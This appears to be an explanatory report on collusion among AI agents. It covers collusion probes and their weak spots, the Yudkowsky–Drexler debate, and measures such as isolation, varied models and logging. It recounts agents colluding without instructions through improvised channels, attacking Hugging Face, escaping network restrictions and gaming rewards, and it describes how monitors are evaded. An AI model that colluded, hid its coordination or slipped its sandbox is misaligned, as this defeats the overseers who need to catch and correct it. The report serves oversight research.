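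An owner can measure reviewers' shared blind spots by planting known faults. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 planted faults and their mistakes are independent, they should miss about one in common. If they miss eight in common, the second reviewer adds little. Monperrus recommends using several reviewers based on different models, and this test would show whether using different models helps. The test wouldn't reveal an agreement to approve a partner's faults, because colluding reviewers could report all the planted ones.

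### How a collusion probe works

Even if the messages, code and reviews all look normal, the agents' activations may show that something is wrong. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, in a model's activations. Rose and colleagues built probes for collusion in five steps.

1. They ran groups of four agents that discussed a case and voted between two options. In some runs they told two of the agents to push for the worse option without being noticed, and gave them a private channel.
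2. After each public message, they recorded the agent's activations at the last token, from layers in the middle of the network. They rescaled these numbers so that each had an average of zero and the same spread. Each agent then had a list of thousands of numbers, *z*.
3. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separated colluders from honest agents. These weights, scaled to a total length of one, form a direction, *d*.
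4. For a new agent, they computed the score *s* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, which is higher the more the agent's activations resemble a colluder's.
5. They combined the scores of the whole group into one number, which raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

They tried five ways to combine the evidence. The simplest takes the highest score in the group. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.9 − 0.15 = 1.75. If all four agents collude and each scores 1.9, the first method gives 1.9 but the second gives zero, because no agent stands out. Instead of using the scores, a third method measures how similar the agents' full lists of activations are, since sending or reading hidden signals may change how an agent processes the conversation.

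No known method is best in every case. Taking the highest value works well when an agent colludes rarely but with a strong signal, while averaging over time works better when the signal is weak but constant. An overseer usually doesn't know which pattern to expect.

### How the probes scored

The training tasks covered 50 scenarios in 17 areas, including medicine and finance. Rose and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to the blackjack game and to six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews and manipulating a stock price. They reported AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best of the five methods in each case.

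| Model running the agents | Code review sabotage | All six kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

GPT-OSS has results for only three of the six kinds of task because, in the other three, its agents refused to collude or didn't succeed at it.

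The table makes the probes look better than they would be in practice, because an owner would have to choose a method before knowing the results. The method that compares full activations scored 0.99 on blackjack with GPT-OSS but 0.57 on code review. The method that subtracts low scores from high ones was nearly perfect on blackjack with Qwen and Llama, but scored 0.40 with GPT-OSS, which is worse than guessing.

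AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector works when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught every colluding blackjack game but only 38% of the colluding runs in the six other kinds of task. The 38% figure is rough because those tasks had only 36 honest runs. Detection was also harder in larger groups. In groups of eight Qwen agents, the best AUROC on those six kinds of task was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

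In the most important test, Rose and colleagues looked for collusion that nobody had requested, applying the probes to the agents that had accepted each other's unverified work. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the probes than it looks, because many of those agents may simply have judged badly, which would leave little collusion to detect. But the results give no reason to expect that the probes would have detected the July 2026 agents, which also colluded without instructions.

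### Three reasons to doubt the high scores

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reuses the 50 voting scenarios in 2,500 new episodes, with groups of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. It adds 1,476 episodes of its code-review task, in which a board votes on one of 36 changes with different hidden flaws. It also describes three pitfalls in earlier tests.

The first is that a detector can use the outcome. If researchers count collusion as successful when all the colluders vote for their chosen option, and run the detector after the vote, the data already includes the votes that define success. A rule that only looked for a vote for that option scored 0.99. Before the vote, the same rule had no votes to check, and the scores of the two AI judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Rose and colleagues had scored their main voting scenarios after the vote. In code review, the rule caught only 15% of attempts at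 a 1% false-alarm rate, because honest boards also approve some flawed changes.

The second pitfall is that a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction to collude, since in the earlier tests every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. To test this, the researchers gave some agents the same instruction with a note saying the agents had decided not to follow it, and these agents refused. Rose and colleagues' probe did not distinguish the refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46. Another published detector, which the researchers rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

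The researchers then trained a new probe with refusers labeled as honest. It separated the two classes perfectly, but it could have relied on the note to do so. When they reran the model on the same public messages without the instruction and the private messages, the probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, and in code review it fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it.

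Removing the text makes the inputs unlike those the probe was trained on, which might explain some of the fall. It can't explain all of it, because another probe still scored 0.73 under the same conditions. A detector of secret instructions would also be useful if an attacker had given an agent such instructions without the overseer's knowledge. It would be much less useful against agents that begin to collude on their own.

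The third pitfall affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read text. In 57% of collusion attempts in the voting task and 52% in code review, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which option each member supported in every round, which they call the best possible reader of the agents' public positions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of attempts in the voting task and 36% in code review, while the new probe caught 86% and 87%. They conclude that text monitors do badly mainly because the public discussion contains so little evidence.

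That conclusion is partly right, but a monitor that reads the text can catch more than 5% of attempts. In the same voting task, a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20%, and the Mistral judge caught 25%, so the colluders' wording must contain some evidence beyond the positions they take. Most attempts without public argument also failed, so text monitors would do better if an owner cared only about successful collusion.

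### What the activations show about decisions

To test whether a probe can read an agent's decision, the researchers gave agents the instruction and told them they were free to choose. Of these, 1,802 joined the collusion and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest cases separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with a score of 0.98. All the agents had the same instruction, so this is good evidence that the activations contain information about the choice.

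However, this probe was much weaker as an alarm. Its best version caught 45% of attempts in the voting task and 49% in code review at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. This would be a serious problem in software work, where owners want their agents to coordinate.

The researchers also trained the goal of colluding into a model's weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. These agents voted for the chosen option 96% of the time, and the probe trained on instructed agents distinguished them from honestly trained ones with a score of 0.995. But at its old threshold, that probe also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. A probe can therefore rank agents well and still need a new threshold for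 each situation. To set that threshold, the owner needs examples of honest work from the same situation.

Agents that know about a probe may be harder to catch. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. False alarms also almost disappeared, so lowering the detection threshold recovered much of the loss. None of these agents had been trained to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

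The researchers also tried their probe on published episodes by Shi and colleagues in which agents had colluded without instructions. The probe did no better than chance, but a simple classifier of the agents' words scored 0.89. The classifier worked because these agents discussed the collusion openly. In a similar set-up studied by Rose and colleagues, the agents almost never mentioned it. An overseer who can't predict whether agents will discuss collusion openly has a reason to monitor both their words and their activations.

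Reading activations also requires access to the model. Developers have that access to their own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights, but the shop's owner can't probe a closed model that another company runs. If A and B came from different companies, perhaps nobody could read the activations of both.

### Why most alarms may be false

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common collusion is. Let *b* be the share of cases that involve collusion, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest cases that it flags by mistake. The probability that an alarm is real is

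*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The strongest code-review probe caught 87% of attempts while flagging 1% of honest cases. Suppose an owner could keep those rates while checking 10,000 code reviews.

| Reviews that involve collusion | Collusion caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 870 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 87 | 99 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

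In the tests, about a third of the code-review episodes were attempts to collude, so nearly all alarms would have been real. If only one review in a thousand involves collusion, the same detector gives about eleven false alarms for each real one. People who investigate the alarms may begin to dismiss them without looking, much as Monperrus describes reviewers approving code.

A stricter threshold can greatly reduce false alarms. In the voting task, the strongest probe still caught 70% of collusion attempts when it flagged only 0.1% of honest groups. If one case in a thousand involved collusion, 10,000 cases would produce 7 real alarms and 10 false ones at those rates. But a probe set to flag 1% of honest cases in the voting task flagged 2.5% when the researchers applied it to code review without resetting the threshold. Over 10,000 cases, that would mean about 250 false alarms instead of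 100.

Rose and colleagues suggest gathering evidence over time. If the evidence from each round of work is three times as likely when the agents are colluding as when they are honest, the combined evidence after seven rounds is 3⁷ = 2,187 times as likely. This would raise the estimated probability of collusion from one in a thousand to about 69%. The calculation assumes that each round provides new evidence. An honest agent with an unusual style would look suspicious in every round for the same reason, and multiplying the evidence would strengthen the false suspicion. Rose and colleagues describe the mathematics but have not yet tested the method on a large scale.

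In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured false alarms in an experiment on one possible step towards collusion. One agent pressed another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret such as a password for releasing software. Before each response, a probe used the second agent's activations to predict whether that agent was about to give in. On Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. It flagged only 5.5% of responses in episodes where the agent always refused, but because leaks made up just 2% of all responses, only 24% of its flags were correct.

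Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Sending each flagged response to a reviewer might be feasible, but stopping the agent at the first flag would have interrupted 59% of the episodes without a leak. A stricter threshold, chosen to stop only about one in twenty of those episodes, caught 10 of the 38 leaks. The probe was barely better than guessing at predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak, so it gave little advance warning. It also flagged many disclosures that the rules allowed.

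If two detectors each had the rates in the table and made independent mistakes, 88% of their joint alarms would be real, even with one colluding case in a thousand. But when Raghav paired the probe with detectors that read text, the best pair caught 9 leaks, compared with 10 for the probe alone, for about the same number of interrupted episodes. The text detectors missed most leaks at such strict thresholds, so requiring agreement mainly discarded leaks that the probe had found.

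## Ways to keep separate AI systems from colluding

Detectors miss some collusion and raise many false alarms, so it would be better to prevent collusion. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks AIs will find ways to cooperate once they are capable enough. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks careful design can prevent collusion even among AIs far more capable than people.

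### The designer and the checker

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. People have a second AI check the designs, but it secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its work. If the checker can verify the commitment, approving the designs serves its own goal, and the designer doesn't need to know what that goal is. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new AI in one of its designs. The checker can see that the new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but people can't. The new AI would be a joint successor like the one Dai described, built without people's knowledge.

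Collusion works only if both AIs gain from it. People could try to prevent that by giving the AIs opposite goals. For example, the checker could score a point for each design in which it finds a fault, and the designer could score a point for each design in which it doesn't. Exactly one of them scores each time, so no agreement about the points can benefit both. But an AI whose goal is to make staples would give up every point in exchange for half the universe. Opposite goals therefore work only if neither AI has any goal except scoring points, and nobody knows how to ensure that in a neural network.

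The checker must also be able to verify the offer. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AIs could do this by reasoning about each other's code, but that people could not. He thinks twenty such AIs with different goals would therefore cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. A reader of the later post *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* compares this to three criminals questioned separately by police. Two know each other well enough to guess each other's story. The third tells a different story and looks like the liar, although the other two had nothing against him.

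### Why Drexler expects collusion to fail

Drexler made the opposing case in a 2019 report and again in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the 2019 argument with comments from 2025. The argument concerns "oracles", systems that answer questions instead of acting by themselves. Several different systems would propose answers and others would criticise them. Developers would control what each system could read and which other systems it could contact. The models would stay fixed and treat each question separately, so they could not repay each other for earlier help. Drexler stresses that the argument does not assume a limit on the systems' intelligence.

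Critics are more likely to expose a deception if they decide independently. Suppose 30 critics examine a deceptive answer and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If their choices are independent, the deception survives only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If they all reason alike, so that either all of them expose it or none do, it survives 90% of the time, and adding critics makes no difference. Drexler wants to use diverse critics so that their choices stay independent, but Yudkowsky thinks very capable AIs would all recognise the same good deal, however differently people had trained them.

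Yudkowsky accepts that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asks how people could use them to stop stronger AIs built a few months later. Drexler answers that these weaker systems could already help people plan and build strong defences.

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 allow a rough test of Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier. They can't settle the dispute, because they were neither superintelligent nor oracles.

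| Condition that makes collusion easier | Was it present in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Few agents | No, there were about 1,200 |
| Collusion can succeed even if some refuse | Yes, refusals did not stop the attack on Hugging Face |
| Similar agents | Yes, most ran on one model and had similar tasks |
| Free communication | Yes, once they had the message board |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Yes, some agents ran for days and posted their results |
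| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | Mostly, since newcomers could read the board |

The one missing condition, a small number of agents, probably mattered little, because a large number is an obstacle mainly when all of them have to join. The incident fits Drexler's account of when collusion is easy, but it counts against the expectation that developers will avoid these conditions for ordinary practical reasons. OpenAI ran thousands of similar agents with a shared repository because that was a convenient way to test a model. Companies also want agents that remember earlier work and keep going for days, rather than fixed models that answer one question at a time.

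The incident is also discouraging for anyone who relies on at least one agent to alert a person. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The investigators' AI analysts found none that tried. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents' choices were not independent. Using other models might have helped, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all of Vaid's trials.

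Yudkowsky's mechanism remains untested because today's agents can't verify one another's commitments by reading weights. But the rival sellers in Anthropic's simulation still fixed prices just by talking. The reasons agents have colluded so far are much simpler than the one Yudkowsky describes, and people can address them.

### What agents can reach and see

Governments have long tried to stop companies from colluding. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, sort governments' methods into penalties, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance, and propose an equivalent of each for AI agents. Much of their evidence comes from simulated markets, so it is uncertain how well the proposals would work for agents that write code.

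Isolating agents removes their opportunity to communicate. The isolation has to cover everything they share, because the July agents, which had no official channel, wrote to each other through a store of software packages. An owner can make such a store read-only for the agents or give each agent a separate copy.

Sealed-bid auctions use a milder form of isolation. Each company submits one secret offer, so a member of a cartel can undercut the others before they notice. The owner of the online shop could likewise have each reviewer submit a verdict before seeing the others'. This takes almost no effort and makes it harder for colluders to check whether their partners are keeping their promises.

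Fully isolated agents do worse when their work is connected. In the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents unaware of each other rarely satisfied a pair of conflicting requests, while one agent given both requests did so in most cases. An owner who worries about collusion may do best to use fewer agents for closely connected work.

Isolation is also hard to make complete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that its models found ways to communicate between isolated tasks during security tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *数千亿Token测安全* (2026) that the researchers had told the agents to exchange messages and had usually given them hints, so the tests show that the models could communicate, but not that they were inclined to. Even complete isolation can't stop instances of the same model from making the same choice without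 communicating.

### Different models and changing partners

Using different models makes agents less alike, which reduces both tacit agreement and shared blind spots. Keppo and colleagues (2025), cited by Idowu and colleagues, found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. However, the second model may be worse than the first.

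Using a different model for the second reviewer is often worthwhile even if that model is weaker. In the earlier example, two reviewers running on one model each missed 10% of faults, and 5.3% of faults got past both. If the owner replaces one with a different model that misses 30% of faults but makes independent mistakes, only 3% get past both. Two copies of the stronger model would do better only if the replacement missed more than 53% of faults. This calculation covers only honest mistakes, and in theory programs with quite different designs can still make agreements by reading each other's code.

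Agents A and B can trade favours because each reviews the other's code. Separating the roles removes that chance. If one group of agents only wrote code and another only reviewed it, reviewers would have no code of their own that needed approval. The owner would score reviewers on the faults they found. This arrangement is less flexible, since reviewers may sit idle while there is code to write.

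Changing partners is another option. In the earlier example without audits, collusion paid if the chance *p* of another round was at least 1/2. Suppose the owner has ten agents and pairs them at random in each round. A given partner then returns in only one later round out of nine, and collusion pays when

0.5 × (1/9) × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5,

which means when *p* is at least 0.9. But this assumes that an agent that reports one partner can still collude with the other eight. If the agents keep a shared list of those that report faults, all nine will refuse to collude with it, and the threshold falls back to 1/2. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest regularly changing the names that agents see, so that they can't recognise old partners. The drawback is that honest agents also lose track of who knows which part of the program.

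### Memory, identities and logs

Limiting memory makes it harder for agents to return favours or pass on a way of cheating. Vaid's experiments give this some support, since an accepted cheat had much less influence on fresh agents that had only an earlier agent's notes.

But long projects such as the C compiler depend on notes. Between runs, an owner could keep the project's notes and delete everything else that agents left in shared storage. This would have denied the agents of 19 July the material that earlier agents left. It would not stop an agent that helps other instances without expecting anything in return, because such an agent doesn't need to remember who helped it.

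People still need a full record, even if the agents don't have one. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging every message, action and change to memory, and auditing some logs at random so that agents can't predict when they'll be checked. Verified identities link each action to an agent and to the person or company running it. Together, these measures make it harder for agents to collude without consequences.

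Knowing each other's identities can also help agents collude. The July agents introduced signatures because they needed to know which messages to trust. A platform could avoid this by showing real identities to overseers and only temporary names to agents.

It is less clear how long an identity should last. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that changes 1% of a penalised model and releases it under a new name with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent. It can also be hard to say who is responsible, for example when a high price results from small choices by many agents. Somebody also has to read the logs, and companies whose agents work together may not want to share them.

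### Why leniency carries over badly

When companies fix prices, regulators often promise immunity to the first one that confesses. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion. MAN had revealed the cartel, so it avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion. Such offers undermine the trust that a cartel needs, because every member has to worry that another will confess first.

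In the online shop, suppose A and B each score 1 point per round for honest work and 2 for approving each other's faults. If one reports the other, the owner takes 4 points from the accused agent, lets the informer keep its 2 points and adds a bounty of 3. An agent now scores more by reporting than by keeping quiet, as the owner intended. But the agents can take turns reporting each other. Each scores 2 + 3 = 5 in the round when it informs and 2 − 4 = −2 in the round when its partner does. Over two rounds each gets 3 points, compared with 2 for honest work, so both gain by producing faults and reporting them.

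The owner could fix this by keeping the bounty below 2, as long as the penalty has an effect. But an agent can start again under another name, which a truck manufacturer can't easily do because it would have to abandon its factories. If the accused agent restarts with a clean record and loses nothing, each agent makes 4 points over two rounds even without a bounty. Idowu and colleagues warn of both problems, and add that agents may file false reports or collude without knowing it.

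In software, rewards for reporting should work better when they are for finding faults than for accusing another agent of intending to collude. The owner can check a fault by asking for a test that makes the program fail, but intent is much harder to check. Owners can also give agents a simple way to contact a person, which would take little effort. Some of the July agents considered reporting but saw no way to do it.

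### Training that doesn't reward cheating

The other measures make collusion harder, but changing how agents are trained could remove their reason to collude. OpenAI gives an example in which an agent had to create a post with a particular time on it, although the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Rewarding agents for saying that a task is impossible would instead teach them to report the problem rather than work around it. But agents could then give up on tasks that are merely hard, so somebody has to check which tasks are impossible.

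Developers can also penalise collusion directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chica and colleagues simulated simple pricing programs that learned to keep prices high. The programs did this less when they lost points for charging more than the market average, and the collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large enough. Language-model agents might get around this rule by agreeing to raise their prices at the same moment, so that none of them would be above the average.

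Penalties in training have a general weakness, which is that an agent gets the same score whether it avoids colluding or colludes in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Yudkowsky makes the same point about training against a detector of bad thoughts, which partly teaches a model to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. It therefore seems wise to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. The developer loses a training signal but keeps a more trustworthy test.

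### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's first changes mostly concerned the opportunity to collude and the detection of collusion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's technical report describes stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network restrictions, and new limits on shared services to stop agents from using them to bypass those restrictions.

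OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and aims to cover every use of a model that has tools. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) adds that classifiers now check the models' internal activations. Staff should hear about a worrying event within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate. That rule might have led staff to escalate on 27 June, when they saw the message board and let the run continue.

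The August plan calls for training with more rewards for honesty, fewer rewards for exploiting weak graders, and practice at resisting messages from unverified channels. It includes no estimate of how much these changes reduce collusion, and nothing in it makes the agents less alike.

These measures were not enough at first. On 20 September an internal research model got around the network restrictions during an ordinary training task and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This fits a warning from researchers that better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents, which Sabin (2026) had reported three weeks earlier in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*.

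OpenAI's later changes were stricter. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured safety document before any leading model continues reinforcement learning (training by rewards). In October the company cut off internet access while training these models and had them practise on an offline copy of the web. In November it brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including METR, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. By then the company accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

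The outside assessors may be the most useful of these changes. In May and June, people at OpenAI saw agents writing to each other and did not act on it, and better sandboxes don't solve that problem. Assessors who report to somebody else have less reason to let a run continue, though they depend on the company for access.

### Cooperative skills and their two uses

Cooperative AI research aims to help AI systems reach and keep agreements that benefit people. To do this, agents need to predict what others will do, explain what they want, make believable promises and follow shared rules, all of which are also useful for collusion. The July agents used a veto rule to protect shared files, which any team of programmers would approve of, but they also used the same board to organise an attack. OpenAI thinks its agents learned to look for improvised channels partly because it had trained them to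 work together through an official one.

Withholding these skills would also cause problems. Agents without them overwrite each other's code and, like Anthropic's translating agents, sometimes sabotage each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for coordination could make agents avoid legitimate teamwork.

Some skills are of little use to colluders, such as asking a person before making a deal on their behalf, or ignoring requests from unofficial channels. Developers can teach these alongside riskier skills. They can also choose whose benefit counts during training. Suppose the shop's owner gains 1 point for each working feature and loses 3 for each fault. If A and B work honestly, each scores 1 and the owner gets 2, for a total of 4. If they approve each other's faults, each scores 2, but the owner gets 2 − 6 = −4, so the total is 0. Training agents to maximise only their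 own joint score therefore teaches them to collude, and adding the owner's score to that target teaches them not to.

The second kind of training works only if the developer notices enough of the faults. If the developer finds a fraction *q* of them, the measured total for colluding is 6 − 6*q*. When *q* is below 1/3, this total is more than the 4 points for honest work, so training meant to benefit everyone would reward collusion.
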